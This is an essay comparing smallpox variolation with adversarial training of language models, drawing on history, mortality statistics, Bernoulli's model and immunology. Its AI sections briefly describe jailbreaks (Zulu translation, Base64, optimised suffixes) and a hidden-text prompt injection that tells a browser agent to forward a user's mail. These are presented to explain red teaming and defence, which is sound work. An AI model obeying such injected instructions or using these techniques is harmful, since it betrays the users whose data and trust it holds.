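# Variolation and adversarial training: does deliberate exposure to attacks give an AI model lasting protection?

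## What was variolation, and what is its counterpart in training AI models?

Variolation was the deliberate infection of a healthy person with material from a smallpox patient. It was meant to cause a mild case of the disease and protect the person from it afterwards. People practised it in China, India, Africa and the Ottoman Empire before it reached London and Boston in 1721, and vaccination gradually replaced it after 1798. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use a roughly similar method called adversarial training. They attack their own model, collect the attacks that work, and train the model on them so that it will resist such attacks in future.

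### The procedure

Smallpox was a viral disease that spread mostly through the air and covered the body with pustules. Its severe form killed about 30% of those infected, and most survivors were pockmarked for life. *Early Efforts at Control*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's 1988 history of the disease, traces variolation to two old observations. Pockmarked people never caught smallpox again, and people who happened to catch it through a scratch fell much less ill than those who caught it in the usual way. Together, these observations suggested deliberately infecting people through a scratch, so that a milder illness would protect them from catching smallpox later.

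The North African method was almost as simple. Cassem Algaida Aga, Tripoli's ambassador in London in the 1720s, described how a surgeon cut the back of a child's hand between thumb and forefinger, put in a little matter from a patient's ripest pustules and wrapped the hand in a handkerchief. Fever came after three or four days, then a few pustules. The ambassador's father had all eight of his children inoculated on one day, and the child with the worst case had no more than twenty pustules.

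*Variolation Techniques, Medical Explanations, and Dissemination in Late Imperial China* (Guan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods from Chinese medical texts of the time, most of which introduced smallpox material through the nose. A practitioner could dress a healthy child in a patient's clothes, which medical writers considered unreliable, or put a plug of cotton soaked in pustule fluid into one nostril. The preferred methods used scabs, either ground up and blown into the nose through a silver or bamboo tube, or mixed with water and cotton into a small pellet and placed in the nostril.

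Every version of variolation gave the recipient real smallpox, caused by the ordinary virus. Some recipients died (commonly 0.5–2%), and recipients could pass the full disease to others. Nobody knows for certain why the illness was usually milder than naturally caught smallpox. Practitioners could not measure a dose, but they had ways to make the material safer. Chinese physicians took it only from children with a light, stable illness. Some preferred scabs whose virus had already passed through more than seven variolated people in succession, although Guan and colleagues found no record that anyone measured a change in the virus. Chinese instructions also called for carrying fresh scabs on the body for up to a month, by which time most of the virus in them was inactive, according to *Early Efforts at Control*.

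Eighteenth-century writers called variolation "inoculation" or "engrafting", a word from gardening. Vaccination originally used cowpox, a separate and much milder virus that also protects against smallpox. Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, infected a boy with cowpox in 1796 and published his results two years later.

### How it reached London and Boston

The age of variolation is uncertain. *Early Efforts at Control* dates its beginning in China to about AD 1000, following a tradition about a holy woman on Mount Emei. Guan and colleagues found no independent evidence for that date or any earlier one. The earliest good evidence is from Jiangxi province, between 1465 and 1572, and the practice spread from there along the Yangtze basin. The Kangxi Emperor later recruited Jiangxi physicians to inoculate at court and in Mongolia.

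It is also unclear how, or whether, variolation spread from China to the Ottoman Empire. Historians have proposed routes along the Silk Road and through Russia, but there is little direct evidence for either. In a 2012 article for the James Lind Library, Arthur Boylston doubts that the practice came from China at all. Ottoman and Indian practitioners both pricked the skin with a needle, and he finds it hard to see how that method could have developed from the Chinese one of putting powder in the nose. The Royal Society in London received two reports of the Chinese method by letter in 1700. The physicians Emanuele Timoni and Jacob Pylarini then sent accounts of the Turkish method in 1714 and 1716 respectively, but British doctors did not act on any of these reports.

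Smallpox scarred the face of Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, wife of the British ambassador in Constantinople, in 1715. Weiss and Esparza (2015), in *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, quote her letter of April 1717 about the old women who went round each September with a nutshell full of smallpox matter and asked people which vein they would like opened. She had her son inoculated in Turkey. In April 1721, during an epidemic in England, she had the surgeon Charles Maitland inoculate her daughter in front of witnesses. A trial followed on condemned prisoners in Newgate, who would be freed if they survived. The organisers exposed one of them to a smallpox patient to test whether the protection was real. After a second trial on orphans, two royal princesses were inoculated in 1722, and the practice became respectable.

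Boston learned of variolation from Africa as well as from Turkey. Cotton Mather, a minister there, wrote to the Royal Society in 1716 that he had heard of the practice from Onesimus, a man he enslaved, many months before he read about it in Timoni's report. When Mather asked whether he had ever had smallpox, Onesimus answered yes and no, explaining that he had undergone an operation that gave him something of the disease and would protect him forever. He showed Mather the scar on his arm. Onesimus said his people were the "Guramantese". Boylston places them in southern Libya, while others read the word as Coromantee, a name for the Akan of present-day Ghana. There is separate evidence that inoculation was common in parts of West Africa. When smallpox returned to Boston in 1721, Mather persuaded the doctor Zabdiel Boylston to try it, and a furious public quarrel began.

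### Attacks on language models

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts. The weights determine how a chatbot answers a question, but answering does not change them. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on its discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same form. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

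A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some are simple. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) lists attackers who translated a forbidden request into Zulu or wrote it in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Other jailbreaks use an automated search to find a string of characters that makes the model comply. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes current models as typically refusing harmful requests in ordinary wording but remaining vulnerable to optimised suffixes, altered words and paraphrases of the same requests.

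In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read while working, and the model follows them instead of doing the user's task. TechInformed, reporting on OpenAI's browser agent, lists emails, documents, calendar invites, forums and web pages as places to hide them. For instance, an attacker might use white text on a white page to instruct the agent to forward the user's mail to a stranger.

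Red teaming is attacking one's own model to find such weaknesses before somebody else does. A tester may try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or a second model may do the attacking. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to attack its own browser agent. The company used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks so that the attacker improves over repeated attempts.

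Red teaming finds attacks that work against a model, but it does not change the model's weights. The comparison with variolation can obscure this, because a body responds to a virus automatically. Red teaming gives the developer a list of successful attacks. The developer can use the list to build a filter or change the software around the model, but only training on it changes the model itself. OpenAI treats this training as a separate step. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it trains updated agents against its best automated attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail".

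That step is adversarial training. *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (2025) defines it as exposing a model to adversarial inputs during training so that it better withstands similar ones in use. The developer pairs each attack with the behaviour the model should have shown. The Zulu request for a poison goes into the training set with a refusal, and training adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the more likely reply. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), an early project with language models, used human attackers. After the first round of training on the failures they had found, they began to have more trouble finding new ones.

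### The comparison

| | Variolation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Pathogen: the variola virus | Attack: a jailbreak, a prompt injection, an altered image |
| Who or what is exposed | Patient | Model, through training that changes its weights |
| Dose | Amount and condition of the pus or scab | Attack strength: how far an image may change, or how much searching goes into a prompt |
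| Protection | Whether the patient falls ill on meeting smallpox again | Attack success rate when someone attacks the model again |

In the last row, both methods are tested by fresh exposure. The Newgate prisoner had to be exposed to a smallpox patient before anyone could call the operation a success, and a model has to face new attacks. Researchers calculate the attack success rate either as the share of attacks that succeed or as the share of harmful requests for which the attacker eventually gets an answer. If an attacker tries 100 jailbreaks on a single request and one works, the rate is 1% by the first method and 100% by the second.

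Donnellan (2019), writing for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reported that its researchers had found a way to "inoculate" machine learning models by "a process similar to vaccination". Richard Nock, who led the group, explained that they trained on slightly distorted images, a "small dose" of adversarial examples, and that the resulting model was "more robust and immune". Variolation would have been a closer comparison, because Nock's group trained on a weak form of the attack they wanted to resist, whereas vaccinators used a different virus from the one people feared.

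The evidence behind the announcement was slight. In *Monge blunts Bayes*, Cranko, Menon and colleagues (2018) mainly prove theorems about how an attacker with a limited budget can defeat a learner. In one of what they call toy experiments, they used a simple classifier to tell 100 handwritten 1s from 100 handwritten 3s, each 8 by 8 pixels. They measured log loss, a penalty that grows as the classifier puts more probability on the wrong answer. At the weakest of four attack strengths, training on attacked images cut the loss on attacked images from 0.11 to 0.02, and at the next strength from 0.25 to 0.12. At the two higher strengths, it increased the loss, from 0.48 to 0.55 and from 0.74 to 0.96.

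This is probably because the attack pushes the two classes together. At full strength, it makes a 1 look like a passable 3, which leaves the classifier little to learn from. These results give some support to the idea of a small dose, but none to Donnellan's further claim that the technique can "withstand very strong attacks." Each test also used the same kind and strength of attack as the training, so the results don't show what would happen with a different one.

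Other groups have since borrowed the vocabulary for techniques that are not adversarial training in the sense above. Leng and colleagues modeled a guard on immune memory. It stores the internal traces of past jailbreaks in a database outside the model and compares new inputs with them, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) discusses "inoculation prompts", which are instructions such as "You give dangerous medical advice." The developer adds them during fine-tuning on flawed data so that the model associates the bad trait with the instruction and shows less of it when the instruction is absent.

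### What "durable" can mean

For a variolated person, durable protection mostly meant protection that lasted for years. A model's weights do not change with time alone, but attacks change, and so do the weights whenever somebody trains the model again. Asking whether a model's protection is durable therefore means asking three separate questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

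One question is whether the protection extends to attacks unlike those in the training set. *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023) gives an early, mixed answer. The researchers added misleading text to simple sums to make a model give wrong answers, then trained the model on such attacks. Afterwards it usually resisted attacks better, even kinds it had not been trained on. But a well-chosen change to the words at the end of the prompt could undo the gain, and in other cases a change of wording stopped an attack that had been working.

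Retention is the protection that remains after further training or modification, whether by the developer, a customer, or an attacker who has downloaded the weights. "Model immunization" is meant to provide this by altering a model before release so that later fine-tuning cannot teach it a chosen harmful skill. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four such methods, mostly on image models. They varied one aspect of the fine-tuning at a time, such as the data or the learning rate (the size of each training step). In many cases the immunized model learned the harmful skill nearly as well as an untreated one.

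The remaining question is renewal, meaning whether the developer can restore protection after a new attack succeeds. OpenAI relies heavily on renewal. It calls robustness to adversarial attacks "a hard, open problem", and Fortune (2025) quotes its view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", along with its plan for a "rapid response loop" of finding attacks and answering them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this because it can replace the model for every user at once. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies, so their protection depends only on breadth and retention.

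## How many lives did variolation save, and how many did it cost?

Nobody fully counted the lives variolation saved or the deaths it caused. From 1722, doctors compared deaths after variolation with deaths from smallpox caught in the usual way ("natural" smallpox). By 1760 a mathematician had worked out what the difference would mean for a whole population. The comparisons favoured variolation by a wide margin, but they left out one of its main harms, which was that inoculated people infected their neighbours with smallpox.

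### The first counts

Thomas Nettleton, a doctor in Halifax, Yorkshire, proposed comparing the death rates from natural smallpox and inoculation in a letter to James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society. He reported that 636 of 3,405 people with natural smallpox had died, or 19%. None of his own inoculated patients had died, and Tröhler (2020), in *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies*, puts their number at 61. This was encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the true risk had been 1 in 50, there would have been no deaths in 61 operations about 29% of the time.

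Jurin advertised for more reports of variolation, which physicians, surgeons, apothecaries and lay women were performing. He recorded only whether each patient lived or died, to avoid arguments about how severe a case was. He also persuaded Zabdiel Boylston to come from Boston, and both men published their totals in 1726. A commentary in the James Lind Library reprints the counts.

| | Deaths from natural smallpox | Rate | Deaths after inoculation | Rate | Ratio of rates |
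|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 844 of 5,759 | 14.7% | 6 of 282 | 2.1% | 6.9 |
| England | 2,848 of 22,151 | 12.9% | 13 of 624 | 2.1% | 6.2 |

The commentary gives ratios of 6.9 and 8, but its text and notes disagree about which belongs to Boston, and 8 matches neither set of counts. Six deaths are too few to estimate the Boston ratio precisely, and the commentary's range for it is about 3 to 15. It is more reassuring that two groups of operators, an ocean apart and using somewhat different methods, both lost about 2% of their patients.

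Later histories usually give natural smallpox a case-fatality rate (the share of people with a disease who die of it) of 20–30%, well above Jurin's 13%. The patients' ages probably explain part of the difference. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, fitted a curve of case fatality by age to old records from Verona. It falls from about 37% at age one to about 12% at age five, reaches its lowest point between ten and fifteen, and climbs again in adults. In cities where smallpox was always present, most patients were small children, so the average rate was high. Boston went years between epidemics, so more of its patients were older children, who were likely to survive. Epidemics also varied in severity, for reasons nobody understood. Some killed more than a third of patients and others fewer than one in thirty.

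David Hartley used these figures to argue that inoculating the whole town of Bury St Edmunds would save about 600 lives. Critics replied in 1733 that the figures were biased because inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health, so their patients were healthier than the people who caught smallpox by chance. The objection was fair, and nobody at the time could measure the effect, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. On the Verona curve, even patients of the safest age had a fatality rate of about 5%, more than twice the rate among the inoculated.

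The table also leaves out people who were never inoculated and never caught smallpox. Voltaire, quoted in Körner's *Mathematics and Smallpox*, reported that people on the Continent thought the English mad to give children "a certain and unpleasant disease to prevent an uncertain evil". At Boston's death rates, inoculation lowered a person's risk of death only if their chance of catching smallpox naturally was above about 15%.

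### Seven epidemics in Boston

How uncertain the evil was depended on the place. Boston kept unusually good records, and *Early Efforts at Control* tabulates seven of its epidemics. The deaths below are the chapter's case numbers multiplied by its rounded fatality rates, so they are approximate. (For 1721 the multiplication gives 841 natural deaths, and the true figure was 844.)

| Year | Natural cases | Fatality | Deaths | Inoculated | Fatality | Deaths |
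|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1721 | 5,759 | 14.6% | 841 | 287 | 2.1% | 6 |
| 1730 | 3,600 | 13.9% | 500 | 400 | 3.0% | 12 |
| 1752 | 5,545 | 9.7% | 538 | 2,124 | 1.4% | 30 |
| 1764 | 699 | 17.7% | 124 | 4,977 | 0.9% | 45 |
| 1776 | 304 | 9.5% | 29 | 4,988 | 0.6% | 30 |
| 1778 | 122 | 32.8% | 40 | 2,121 | 0.9% | 19 |
| 1792 | 232 | 29.8% | 69 | 9,152 | 2.0% | 183 |

For 1752, the chapter also gives figures for people who weren't inoculated. Boston then had 9,686 inhabitants who had never had smallpox. Of these, 1,843 left town, 2,124 accepted inoculation, 5,545 caught the disease naturally, and 174 stayed and escaped it. Voltaire's "uncertain evil" was nearly certain that year for those who stayed without inoculation, 97% of whom fell ill.

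By 1792 the pattern had reversed, with inoculation killing about 183 people in Boston and natural smallpox about 69. Inoculation killed more people because it accounted for 97% of the town's smallpox that year, infecting 9,152 people, while only 232 caught the disease naturally. Natural smallpox was still about fifteen times as deadly per person infected, so the higher death total for inoculation doesn't mean the town would have done better without it.

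At the 1792 death rates, inoculating the 9,152 people caused more deaths than it prevented only if fewer than about 7% of them would otherwise have caught smallpox. If natural smallpox had been as mild as in 1752, the threshold would have been about 21%. In fact, of the 453 susceptible residents who stayed in town without inoculation, 232, or about half, caught the disease.

This reasoning has two weak points. The 9,152 included 1,038 people from outside Boston, some of whom might have been safe at home that year. At the average death rate, about 21 of them would have died. Some of the 232 natural cases may also have caught the disease from inoculated people. If so, the epidemic would have been smaller without inoculation, and the share of residents infected exaggerates the danger the inoculated people would otherwise have faced. Even so, only a very large correction would bring that share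 from one half down to 7%.

### Bernoulli's model

Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician trained in medicine, asked how much longer people would live on average if smallpox disappeared. Charles-Marie de La Condamine, who was campaigning for inoculation in France, gave him data and began reading Bernoulli's paper to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris in March 1760. An English version with a modern commentary appeared as Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*.

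Bernoulli had no reliable figures for the risk at each age, so he assumed that at every age, one in eight people who had not yet had smallpox would catch it each year, and one in eight of those who caught it would die. He also assumed that survivors never caught it again. For deaths from all causes, he used a table that the astronomer Edmund Halley had drawn up from records in Breslau, and applied it to an imaginary generation of 1,300 newborns.

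Suppose that N of them are still alive at age x, and that s of these have never had smallpox. Over the next year about s/8 will catch it and about s/64 will die of it. Other diseases kill people too, and Bernoulli assumed that they were equally dangerous to those who had had smallpox and those who had not. Put together, these conditions give a differential equation with the solution

s = 8N / (7e^(x/8) + 1)

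where e is about 2.718. At birth x is 0, so s equals N and nobody has had smallpox. At age five the formula leaves 57% of the living still susceptible, and at twenty only 9%. From s Bernoulli calculated the smallpox deaths in each year of life, which came to about 98 of the 1,300 by age 24. He then worked out how many people would have been alive at each age without those deaths, allowing for the fact that a child saved from smallpox could still die of something else.

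In Halley's table, 565 of the 1,300 reach the age of 25. Without smallpox, 644 would, and life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

Dietz and Heesterbeek found a formula that gives nearly the same answer in one step:

L₀ = L(1 − cu) / (1 − c)

Here L is life expectancy with smallpox, L₀ is life expectancy without it, c is the case-fatality rate, and u is the share of the whole population that has not yet had the disease. If smallpox killed one person in eight at birth, abolishing it would multiply life expectancy by 8/7, which is the effect of dividing by 1 − c. The term cu reduces this gain because victims live for a while before they catch the disease. With L at 26.58 years, c at 1/8 and u at about 19%, L₀ is 29 years 8 months.

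This describes a world without smallpox, but inoculation itself killed some people. Bernoulli therefore supposed that it killed 1 in 200 newborns and protected the rest completely. Life expectancy fell only to 29 years 7 months. At the 2.1% death rate that Jurin and Boylston had recorded, it would have been about 29 years 1 month, still two and a half years longer than without inoculation. Inoculation would have had to kill about one child in 9.4 to eliminate the average gain.

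Bernoulli thought the state should favour inoculation even then, because the deaths would be among infants, whom he called "children useless to the State", and more people would survive to working age. His answer depended heavily on whose interests he counted.

The model has other limits, some of which Bernoulli recognised. He assumed that the yearly risk of infection was the same at every age, but smallpox deaths in The Hague, which a later mathematician used to improve the model, imply that the risk varied greatly and peaked at about age seven. Bernoulli also assumed that children who escaped smallpox were no frailer than other children. If smallpox mostly killed children who would soon have died of something else, the real gain was smaller than he calculated.

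### D'Alembert's objection

Jean d'Alembert, a French mathematician and co-editor of the *Encyclopédie*, attacked the paper at the Academy in November 1760. He argued that even if inoculation lengthened the average life, this did not settle what a person should do.

D'Alembert, in *On the Duration of Life*, assumes that inoculation kills 1 in 300 people. Someone who expects to live another *a* years then gives up an average of a/300 years in exchange for a gain of *c* years. For a newborn, Bernoulli's figures give an average loss of 32 days and a gain of three years. But the person runs the whole risk within a month, while the extra years come at the end of life, when age and illness have made them worth less. D'Alembert thought a correct calculation would give more weight to the immediate danger and less to the distant years, but admitted he could only guess how much.

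He also imagined a lottery in which half the players die at once and the other half live for a hundred years. The average is fifty years, which is more than many people can otherwise expect, but most people would probably still refuse to play.

The lottery is a good argument against judging only by average length of life. It is less persuasive about inoculating infants, because the three-year gain is an average over many children who gained nothing and a few who gained decades, rather than three years added to the end of each life. In Bernoulli's table, smallpox kills 17 of the 1,300 children in their first year, whereas inoculating all of them at birth, at a risk of 1 in 200, would kill six or seven. On his assumptions, inoculation would leave more children alive at their first birthday. Even at a risk of 2.1%, it would do so by their second. The benefit would take longer to appear if babies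 caught smallpox less often than he assumed, as the Hague figures suggest.

D'Alembert's argument was stronger for adults. A man of forty who had never had smallpox might well continue to avoid it, and he had an established life to lose. Bernoulli conceded that such people might need "special calculations".

Tröhler sees the quarrel as an early case of medicine's continuing difficulty in judging how far results from groups apply to a single patient. In a 1768 letter, translated by Dietz and Heesterbeek, Bernoulli complained of d'Alembert's "enormous platitudes" and said he had stopped reading him. But d'Alembert had also devised another way to remove one cause of death from a life table. His method uses the recorded deaths from that cause at each age, and it works for diseases that leave no immunity, such as cancer.

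### Smallpox caught from the inoculated

D'Alembert was concerned with people who could weigh the risk for themselves or their children. Their neighbours had no such choice, and could catch full-strength smallpox from an inoculated person with even the mildest case.

Jurin's tables did not separately count people who died after catching smallpox from someone who had been inoculated. A woman who caught it from a neighbour's inoculated child and died would have been listed among the natural cases, if at all. The 2% death rate therefore measures only the danger to the inoculated patient, and nobody knows how many other people died this way.

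Bernoulli tried to estimate this harm. According to the commentary in Bernoulli and Blower, he reckoned that universal inoculation would produce 13 artificial cases for every 8 natural ones that occurred at the time. But he took an artificial case to be 13 times less severe and 4 times less contagious, because it produced fewer pustules. He concluded that natural smallpox spread 32 times as much infection as inoculation would. He had no measurements of contagion to support these figures. They are also for a country where everyone is inoculated, but in practice inoculated people lived among many who were not. An inoculated child who felt well enough to go out might meet more of these unprotected people than a child seriously ill in bed with natural smallpox.

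The Suttons, a family of inoculators, treated patients on a large scale. Thomas Dimsdale, the English physician who inoculated Catherine the Great in 1768, complained that they let newly infected patients move about freely and that many of those patients' contacts caught smallpox. He wrote in 1781 that "more lives are now lost in London than before inoculation commenced".

He may have been right about the numbers, since the risk of dying of smallpox did rise in large English towns towards the end of the century. It is harder to blame inoculation for the rise, because those towns tended to neglect it. A town where a few families paid for inoculation and the rest went without had a steady supply of new infections and plenty of people to catch them.

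Dimsdale's remedy was "general inoculation". An inoculator would treat every susceptible person in a village at the same time and isolate anyone too ill for the operation, so the patients would have nobody to infect. George Washington did something similar in 1777, when he ordered the inoculation of all new recruits to the Continental army. In 1793 the physician John Haygarth published a plan to rid Great Britain of smallpox. It combined systematic inoculation with isolation of the sick, inspectors in each district, rewards for poor people who kept the rules and fines for those who broke them.

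Boston came closer than most places to doing this. It inoculated people under supervision, included the poor, and enforced quarantine, and natural cases fell from thousands in 1752 to hundreds in later epidemics. The table doesn't show how much of that fall was due to inoculation and how much to quarantine. In principle, inoculation could also protect people who weren't inoculated, because the virus would have fewer people to infect. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that smallpox could not have sustained itself once about 80% of people were immune from birth. This assumes that inoculated people infect nobody, which is why isolating them mattered so much.

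### Attempts to make the operation safer

Operators could also try to make the illness milder. It was usually mild already, possibly because of how the virus entered the body. Milton (2012), in *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?*, argues that natural infection probably began deep in the lungs, from fine airborne particles, and that virus placed in the skin or nose spread less widely through the body.

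Some of his evidence comes from families of smallpox patients. In one survey, researchers found the virus in the throats of 27% of 59 unvaccinated contacts, but only one contact became ill. The researchers vaccinated everyone they examined, though probably too late to prevent the disease. In an early experiment, only 10% of monkeys developed a general rash when the virus was placed in the mouth or nose, but all of them did when it was scratched into the windpipe.

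The route of infection does not fully explain the differences in severity. In the same experiment, 70–80% of the monkeys infected through the skin developed a general rash, yet in people the skin method was usually milder than the Chinese nasal method. According to Milton, nobody knows how much the dose or the patients' age and health contributed.

Chinese practitioners focused mainly on the material they used for inoculation. Guan and colleagues report that inoculators in Songjiang, now part of Shanghai, passed scabs from one variolated person to the next, while those in Huzhou took material from mild natural cases. The Songjiang practice resembles how modern vaccine makers sometimes weaken a virus by growing it through many generations, but the inoculators may simply have been selecting mild cases at each step.

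European doctors at first made variolation worse by cutting deeper than the Turkish inoculators had and by weakening their patients beforehand with bleeding, purging and a meagre diet. Edward Jenner went through six weeks of this preparation as a boy in 1756 and was emaciated by the end. In the 1760s Robert Sutton and his six sons went back to something like the Turkish method, making a shallow cut, using fresh fluid from a pustule and leaving off the dressing. They also shortened the preparation, or skipped it if an epidemic was close.

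The risk seems to have fallen at about this time. An article on the London physician William Watson in the James Lind Library puts the death rate below 0.2% by 1765. The rate was higher in Boston, at 0.9% in 1764 and 2.0% in 1792. The Suttons changed several things at once, so their success could not show which changes mattered.

Watson tried to find out by experiment in 1767, when he inoculated 74 children in three trials at the Foundling Hospital, a London home for abandoned children. They all ate the same food, wore similar clothes and slept in the same dormitories. In the first two trials he gave one group mercury, a fashionable preparation that he distrusted, another a mild laxative, and a third nothing. In the third trial he gave no medicine and took the matter for inoculation from a late, almost healed pustule. At a death rate of 1 in 500, he could expect no deaths among 74 children,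 so he had attendants count each child's pocks instead.

In the first trial, the untreated children averaged 26 pocks and those given mercury averaged 7, largely because one untreated child had 200. Without that child, the untreated average falls to about 9. In the second trial, the untreated children did better, averaging 18 pocks compared with 72 for those given mercury, largely because one child in the mercury group had 440.

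Watson concluded that mercury added nothing to a mild laxative, and that matter from a late pustule gave worse results than matter from an earlier one. Modern statistical tests on his counts show no significant difference between any of the preparations or sources, but with only seven to twenty children in each group, the tests could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. Still, the trials did not support the weeks of dosing that doctors had been charging for, and most of the children had very few pocks whatever Watson gave them.

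### Vaccination and the British ban

Even after these improvements, inoculated people could spread smallpox. Jenner's cowpox solved this problem because it rarely passed from one person to another and almost never caused more than a single sore. Within three years of its publication in 1798, Jenner's book was available in five other languages, and he estimated that at least 100,000 people in Britain had received cowpox.

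A last use of variolation was to test vaccination, its successor. Doctors inoculated vaccinated people with smallpox to see whether they would resist it, as Jenner had done with his first patient. By 1803, doctors in Germany had tested more than 8,000 of 17,000 vaccinated people this way.

Bernoulli's case for variolation no longer applied once vaccination was widely available. He had compared variolation with leaving people to catch smallpox, but the alternative was now vaccination, which was safer and did not spread smallpox to others. Russia banned variolation in 1805, Prussia in 1835, Great Britain in 1840 and British India in 1870. The practice remained common in Afghanistan and parts of Pakistan until the 1970s, and sometimes caused many deaths.

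## How long did protection against smallpox last?

People who survived natural smallpox were almost always protected for life. Variolated people probably were too, since variolation gave them the same disease, but nobody followed them for long enough to be sure. Vaccination usually prevented illness for about five years. After that, a growing share of vaccinated people could catch smallpox, although they were less likely to die of it than unvaccinated people. A second vaccination restored their protection.

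### How the body remembers a virus

Immune memory depends on white blood cells called lymphocytes, mainly B cells and T cells. Each lymphocyte carries receptors that fit a particular antigen, a piece of foreign material that the immune system can recognise. According to *The Pathogenesis, Pathology and Immunology of Smallpox and Vaccinia*, another chapter of the World Health Organization's history, the body has one or a few B cells to fit every imaginable antigen. A person who has never been exposed to smallpox therefore already has a few cells that match it.

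During an infection, cells called macrophages take up some of the virus, process it and present its antigens to lymphocytes. A B cell whose receptors match an antigen divides into many identical cells. Many of these become plasma cells, which release antibodies. These proteins attach to the virus and can stop it from infecting other cells. Matching T cells also multiply. Some help regulate the response, and others kill infected cells, often before those cells finish assembling new virus.

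The immune response is slow the first time because so few cells match the virus. In smallpox patients, antibodies began to rise around the sixth day of illness, about 18 days after infection. After a first vaccination they took more than 10 days to appear, but after a second they often took less than 7. The second response is faster because some cells from the first survive as memory B cells and memory T cells.

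Some plasma cells also live long and keep releasing antibodies, so the blood may already contain antibodies when the virus returns. *Vaccinia Virus*, a 2024 review, describes how memory B cells replenish these plasma cells.

Immune memory can last without the virus staying in the body. Herpes viruses remain after recovery and can cause illness again years later, but nobody ever traced a case of smallpox to a person who had recovered from it months or years before. For that memory to protect someone, the new antigens must closely match the old ones. Cowpox protected people against smallpox because the two viruses have very similar antigens, whereas influenza's antigens keep changing.

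### After smallpox and after variolation

Bernoulli assumed that nobody caught smallpox twice, and he was nearly right. Observations in Sheffield, reported in 1889, and the later experience of an Indian smallpox specialist both suggested that about 1 in 1,000 pockmarked people had a second attack. Field workers in the eradication campaign of the 1960s and 1970s thought even this rate was too high. They saw many thousands of cases of the severe form of smallpox and hardly ever found one in a person with pockmarks.

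Reviews still often describe this protection as lifelong. *Orthopoxvirus Zoonoses* (Gieryńska, Szulc-Dąbrowska and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the reasons that eradication was possible, since a survivor could not become a new source of infection. But the figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from people whose smallpox was bad enough to scar them. Variolated people usually had a much milder illness with few pocks, which may have left a weaker immune memory.

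Some indirect evidence suggests that milder infections gave shorter protection. Variola minor, a mild variety of smallpox, killed 1% of patients or fewer, compared with 20% or more for the ordinary variety, variola major, according to *Smallpox and Vaccinia* (1999). Doctors could check a survivor's remaining immunity by vaccinating them. A typical sore showed that the vaccine virus had multiplied in the skin. Survivors of variola minor resisted vaccination for a much shorter time than survivors of variola major.

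This comparison applies only loosely to variolation, because variolated people had been infected with the ordinary smallpox virus, even if it made them less ill. Resisting a later vaccination is also different from resisting smallpox. The vaccine virus might grow in the skin of a person who still had enough immune memory to stop smallpox before it made them ill.

The direct evidence on variolation comes from following up inoculated people. James Jurin published yearly reports on them from 1723 to 1727, and *Early Efforts at Control* accepts these as showing that the operation gave immunity, because by 1727 the inoculated had had ample chance to catch natural smallpox. The argument is reasonable, because if one susceptible person in eight caught smallpox each year, as Bernoulli later assumed, 41% of unprotected people would have caught it within four years. In a group of several hundred, that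 would have been far too many cases to overlook.

But four or five years is a small part of a life, and Jurin relied on whatever his correspondents chose to report. Nobody ran a controlled study comparing variolated people with others over several decades, so the belief that variolation protected for life rests mainly on the experience of people who had survived natural smallpox.

### The challenge test

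Doctors could also test immunity directly, by inoculating a supposedly protected person with smallpox. If the person was not immune, a sore appeared at the site after three or four days, fever began on about the eighth day and a rash followed two or three days later. An immune person developed only inflammation around the puncture. Immunologists call this a challenge test. It was strong evidence of early resistance because the doctor knew that the patient had been exposed to live virus.

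Jenner tested James Phipps, the boy he had vaccinated in May 1796, by inoculating him with smallpox in July and again nearly five years after the vaccination. The second time, he saw only local inflammation. He also vaccinated a series of children and, some months later, inoculated some with smallpox, exposed others to the air around smallpox patients, and did both to the rest. All of them resisted the disease. Benjamin Waterhouse got the same result with seven people in Boston in 1800, and by 1803 German tests on more than 8,000 vaccinated people had left little doubt that vaccination protected people in the short term.

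The tests could not show how long the resistance would last. Jenner's book had come out only in 1798, so in 1803 hardly anyone had been vaccinated more than five years earlier. Repeated tests on the same person didn't help, because each one was another exposure to smallpox and might renew the person's immunity. By his second test, Phipps had been exposed to both cowpox and smallpox, so the result was weak evidence of how well cowpox alone would have protected him.

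Jenner had some evidence about longer periods. He tested several people who had caught cowpox naturally by exposing them to smallpox. Slifka (2005), in *The Future of Smallpox Vaccination*, reports that those tested 25, 27, 31, 38 and 53 years after catching cowpox were fully protected. These cases show that resistance could last for decades, but not how often it did. Jenner wrote that he had "purposely selected" people who had caught cowpox long before. They were also country people who might have caught cowpox more than once, or been exposed to smallpox in the meantime without falling ill.

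Jenner also knew of people who seemed to have had cowpox but caught smallpox later, and local doctors told him that cowpox did not reliably prevent smallpox. He concluded that these people had caught some other infection from the cows, which he called "spurious" cowpox, or had received matter that had gone bad. He was partly right, since several diseases cause sores on a cow's teats. But he kept using this explanation as more vaccinated people caught smallpox, and it allowed him to dismiss almost any failure. He believed until his death in 1823 that proper vaccination protected for life.

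### Smallpox returns to vaccinated countries

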